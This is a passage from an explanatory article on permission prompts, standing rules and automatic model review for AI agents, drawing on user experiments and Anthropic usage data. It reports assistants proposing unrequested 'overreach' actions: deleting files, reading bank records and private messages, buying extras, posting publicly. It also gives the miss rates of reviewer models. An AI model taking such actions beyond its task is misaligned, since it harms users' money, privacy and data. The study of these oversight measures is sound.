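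The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time over one day because people also had to set them. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The group's 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

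In hindsight, "never" would have been an easy choice for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and blocking them would not have interfered with any task. But only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would propose, so it is understandable that they wanted to keep the option open.

The automatic reviewer in this experiment could only allow an action or refer it to the user, and it referred all seven overreach actions. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including booking the ride to the airport. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a reviewer's questions, and provides little evidence about products in which the reviewer can block an action itself.

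### Why did people with rules approve more?

The "allow" rules account for little of the difference. If participants had refused all 15 actions that ran under those rules, 54 percent of the overreach would still have gone ahead, compared with 40 percent for people who answered every prompt.

"Never" rules may also have raised the 67 percent approval rate by removing the most cautious people from the count. Anyone who banned access to private information never saw a prompt about it, so the rate reflects only people who were open to allowing it. This can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40 percent blocking rate includes every action that a "never" rule stopped.

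Fatigue from repeated prompts is also a weak explanation. People who answered all 18 prompts should have been the most tired, but they approved the smallest share of the overreach. The group with rules saw fewer prompts, and about half of those prompts were for overreach, compared with 39 percent for people who answered every prompt.

The people with rules may simply have wanted these actions. The experiment counted anything beyond the assigned task as overreach, and a traveller may be glad of a $12 insurance policy they forgot to request. Nearly everyone in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But the group with rules also had the highest approval rate for each of the other actions, including the more intrusive ones.

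| Overreach action | Asking each time | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
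| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. Taking those answers into account barely reduced the difference in approvals between standing rules and automatic review. The answers also predicted people's behavior poorly. Participants with standing rules were asked 56 times to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

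Setting rules may have reassured people. Someone who has just told the assistant to ask before spending money may feel protected when it does ask, and give less thought to the purchase. If so, the group with rules might have reported feeling more in control or less unsure of their choices. But all three groups reported high control, and none of the five ratings, which also covered effort and understanding, differed reliably between the group with rules and the others. This is only weak evidence against reassurance, because each rating came from a single question at the end of the day, the groups were small, and Yan did not ask how risky the actions seemed.

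We can't tell from the experiment what caused the difference, because the three designs varied in several ways. The people with rules had an extra task beforehand, thought about actions in broad categories, and saw a different set of prompts. Assignment also wasn't fully random, since 19 of the 35 people with rules were recruited later, in a round that filled only that group. The result was similar without those 19, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less overreach than people who answered every prompt, but that leaves only 16 people with rules.

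To test directly whether setting rules reassures people, researchers could have two groups set rules, secretly ignore one group's rules, and show both groups the same prompts. A third group would see those prompts without setting any rules. If both rule-setting groups approved more prompts than the third group, setting rules would itself be making people less careful.

The money and messages in the experiment were not real. Asking each time did not protect people well either, since they approved two in five of the actions that nobody had requested.

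### Rules that allow too much

Developers who use Claude Code have the opposite problem from Yan's participants. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5 percent of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. Only 49.5 percent had written any rule allowing shell commands, so nearly all the users who had written one had apparently made it very broad.

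A rule that allows Python is broader than it sounds, because a Python script can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger. Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing any command. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

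The two groups probably wrote such different rules because they wrote them at different times. Yan's participants set theirs before the assistant had interrupted them, so "ask" seemed to have no downside. Developers often write a rule because prompts have repeatedly interrupted them, and the quickest way to stop the interruptions is to allow too much. Developers are also more used to running commands and may be more willing to accept the risk.

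Even a well-chosen rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan's experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category in advance. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 real tools into categories from their names and descriptions. If a user had banned one category, the system would have failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the tools outside it. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent.

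Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so errors may be less common in ordinary use. But the model gave each tool a single label, regardless of how the agent used it. A tool that runs shell commands would get the same label whether the agent was listing the files in `old-exports` or deleting them.

### Learning the rules from past answers

If people write poor rules, software might infer better ones from their earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with 205 people in the United States, who imagined training a personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, such as retrieving tax records, they decided which personal data the assistant could share and whether each yes or no applied once or permanently.

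The researchers then built a program to predict the lasting answers from each person's earlier choices and those of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Guessing "always share" for every request would have been right 69 percent of the time. Without any of the person's earlier choices, the program did slightly worse than that, at 66.9 percent.

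It did worst with some of the data people would least want to expose, correctly predicting only 59 percent of decisions about payment details, compared with all of those about fitness goals. With payment details it nearly always erred on the side of caution, refusing 87.5 percent of the permissions people had given. Across all types of data, however, it would have shared 15.2 percent of what people wanted to keep private.

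These scores measure agreement with people's choices, not whether the choices were wise. At least once, 97.0 percent of participants shared data that the task didn't require. When people mistakenly thought data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A program that learns from these choices will also learn people's mistakes.

Such a program could also learn from approvals that people gave only because they were tired. This was probably a minor problem in the experiment, which took 18 minutes and began by asking people about their privacy concerns. It could be much worse in a product that learns from months of hurried clicking. If a user approves 97 percent of prompts without reading them, a program that approved everything would be 97 percent accurate at predicting that user's decisions.

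Wu and colleagues trained their predictor only on lasting answers, so a careless yes to a single request would not count. That helps a little, but a tired user may well choose "always" just to stop the prompts. The researchers also want users to be able to revoke permissions and decide uncertain cases themselves. Their study covered only data sharing, and people's habits may be a worse guide to deletions. For example, approving the deletion of 50 temporary folders does not show that a user would approve deleting a folder of photographs.

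### A model in place of the user

Automatic review doesn't depend on users' patience, and unlike a standing rule, it can assess each action. In Claude Code, the reviewing model is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to ordinary permission prompts.

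During automatic review, the user's "never" rules still block actions and "ask" rules still produce prompts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. However, Anthropic suspends very broad "allow" rules because they would let almost any command skip the check.

The best evidence that automatic review prevents harm in real work is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious, unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested and is consistent with the results of its experiment with paid testers.

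Anthropic did not randomly assign people to the two modes, and those who chose automatic review while it was still optional may have been more experienced. The sessions also came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although both modes were equally dangerous. The comparison could also be biased against automatic review, which lets an agent work longer without interruption and so gives it more chances to do damage in a single session. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of all sessions in each mode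 that caused serious harm, which would be a more useful comparison.

Independent tests by Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) and by Wu and colleagues, who gave the `make clean` example, found higher miss rates when requests were ambiguous or commands hid the harm.

Anthropic has nevertheless made automatic review the normal way to use its agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, automatic review began as an optional preview, initially for teams. Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code in August, and announced on 22 October that most of its Claude apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In recent versions of Claude Code, automatic review is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. Kiro's version, released in November, is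 off by default.

The new default matters because many people never change default settings. A user who starts Claude Code today may let a model judge the risk without considering the alternatives, although a notice appears the first time. Anthropic warns in its documentation that automatic review "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace the user's own review of sensitive operations. To follow that advice, users have to recognise which operations are sensitive before the agent begins.

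For most people, automatic review is probably still safer than the way they answer prompts now. The benefit is less clear for a careful user who gets few prompts, or for someone whose most important limits are easy to write as "never" rules.

### What do fewer prompts do to the sense of risk?

Each prompt reminds the user that the agent could do something harmful. With fewer reminders, people might come to think the agent is safer than it is. But rare prompts might also seem more serious.

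Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and ten are dangerous. If the user has to approve each one, one prompt in 100 concerns a dangerous action. If a reviewer allows 970 harmless actions and refers the other 30 to the user, one prompt in three concerns a dangerous action. A user who knew that would have good reason to study all 30 prompts.

Yan's results don't suggest that people become more careful in this way. In the group with automatic review, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants were told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved 46 percent of the overreach, while people who saw a prompt for everything approved 40 percent. The difference may be due to chance, but they showed no sign of the extra caution the prompts warranted. People may need longer than one simulated day to learn what a rare prompt means, or the prompt may need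 to include the reviewer's specific concern.

People may also learn caution from seeing an agent make bad requests. In the study of data sharing, 17.2 percent of participants never chose "always share" when the agent requested only necessary data, compared with 25.6 percent when it sometimes requested data the task didn't need. An automatic reviewer that blocks bad requests prevents the harm they would cause, but may leave users with less evidence that the agent makes mistakes.

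Records of how people use agents can't show how much risk those people perceive. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent seemed safer or because it needed less help. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a satisfied customer who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who does this may think the work is low-risk, or may know the risk and accept it to get the work done.

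Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on how risky the task feels. If automatic review makes tasks feel safer, people may also stop doing the checks that the reviewer can't do, such as noticing that the agent has misunderstood which photographs are duplicates.

Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer prompts change users' sense of risk. Yan asked about control, and Anthropic has published counts of what people did. A study could randomly assign users to prompts or automatic review for a month, ask them each week how likely the agent was to delete something they needed, and compare their answers with what it deleted. If automatic review lowered users' estimates more than it lowered the real danger, it would have made them safer but overconfident.
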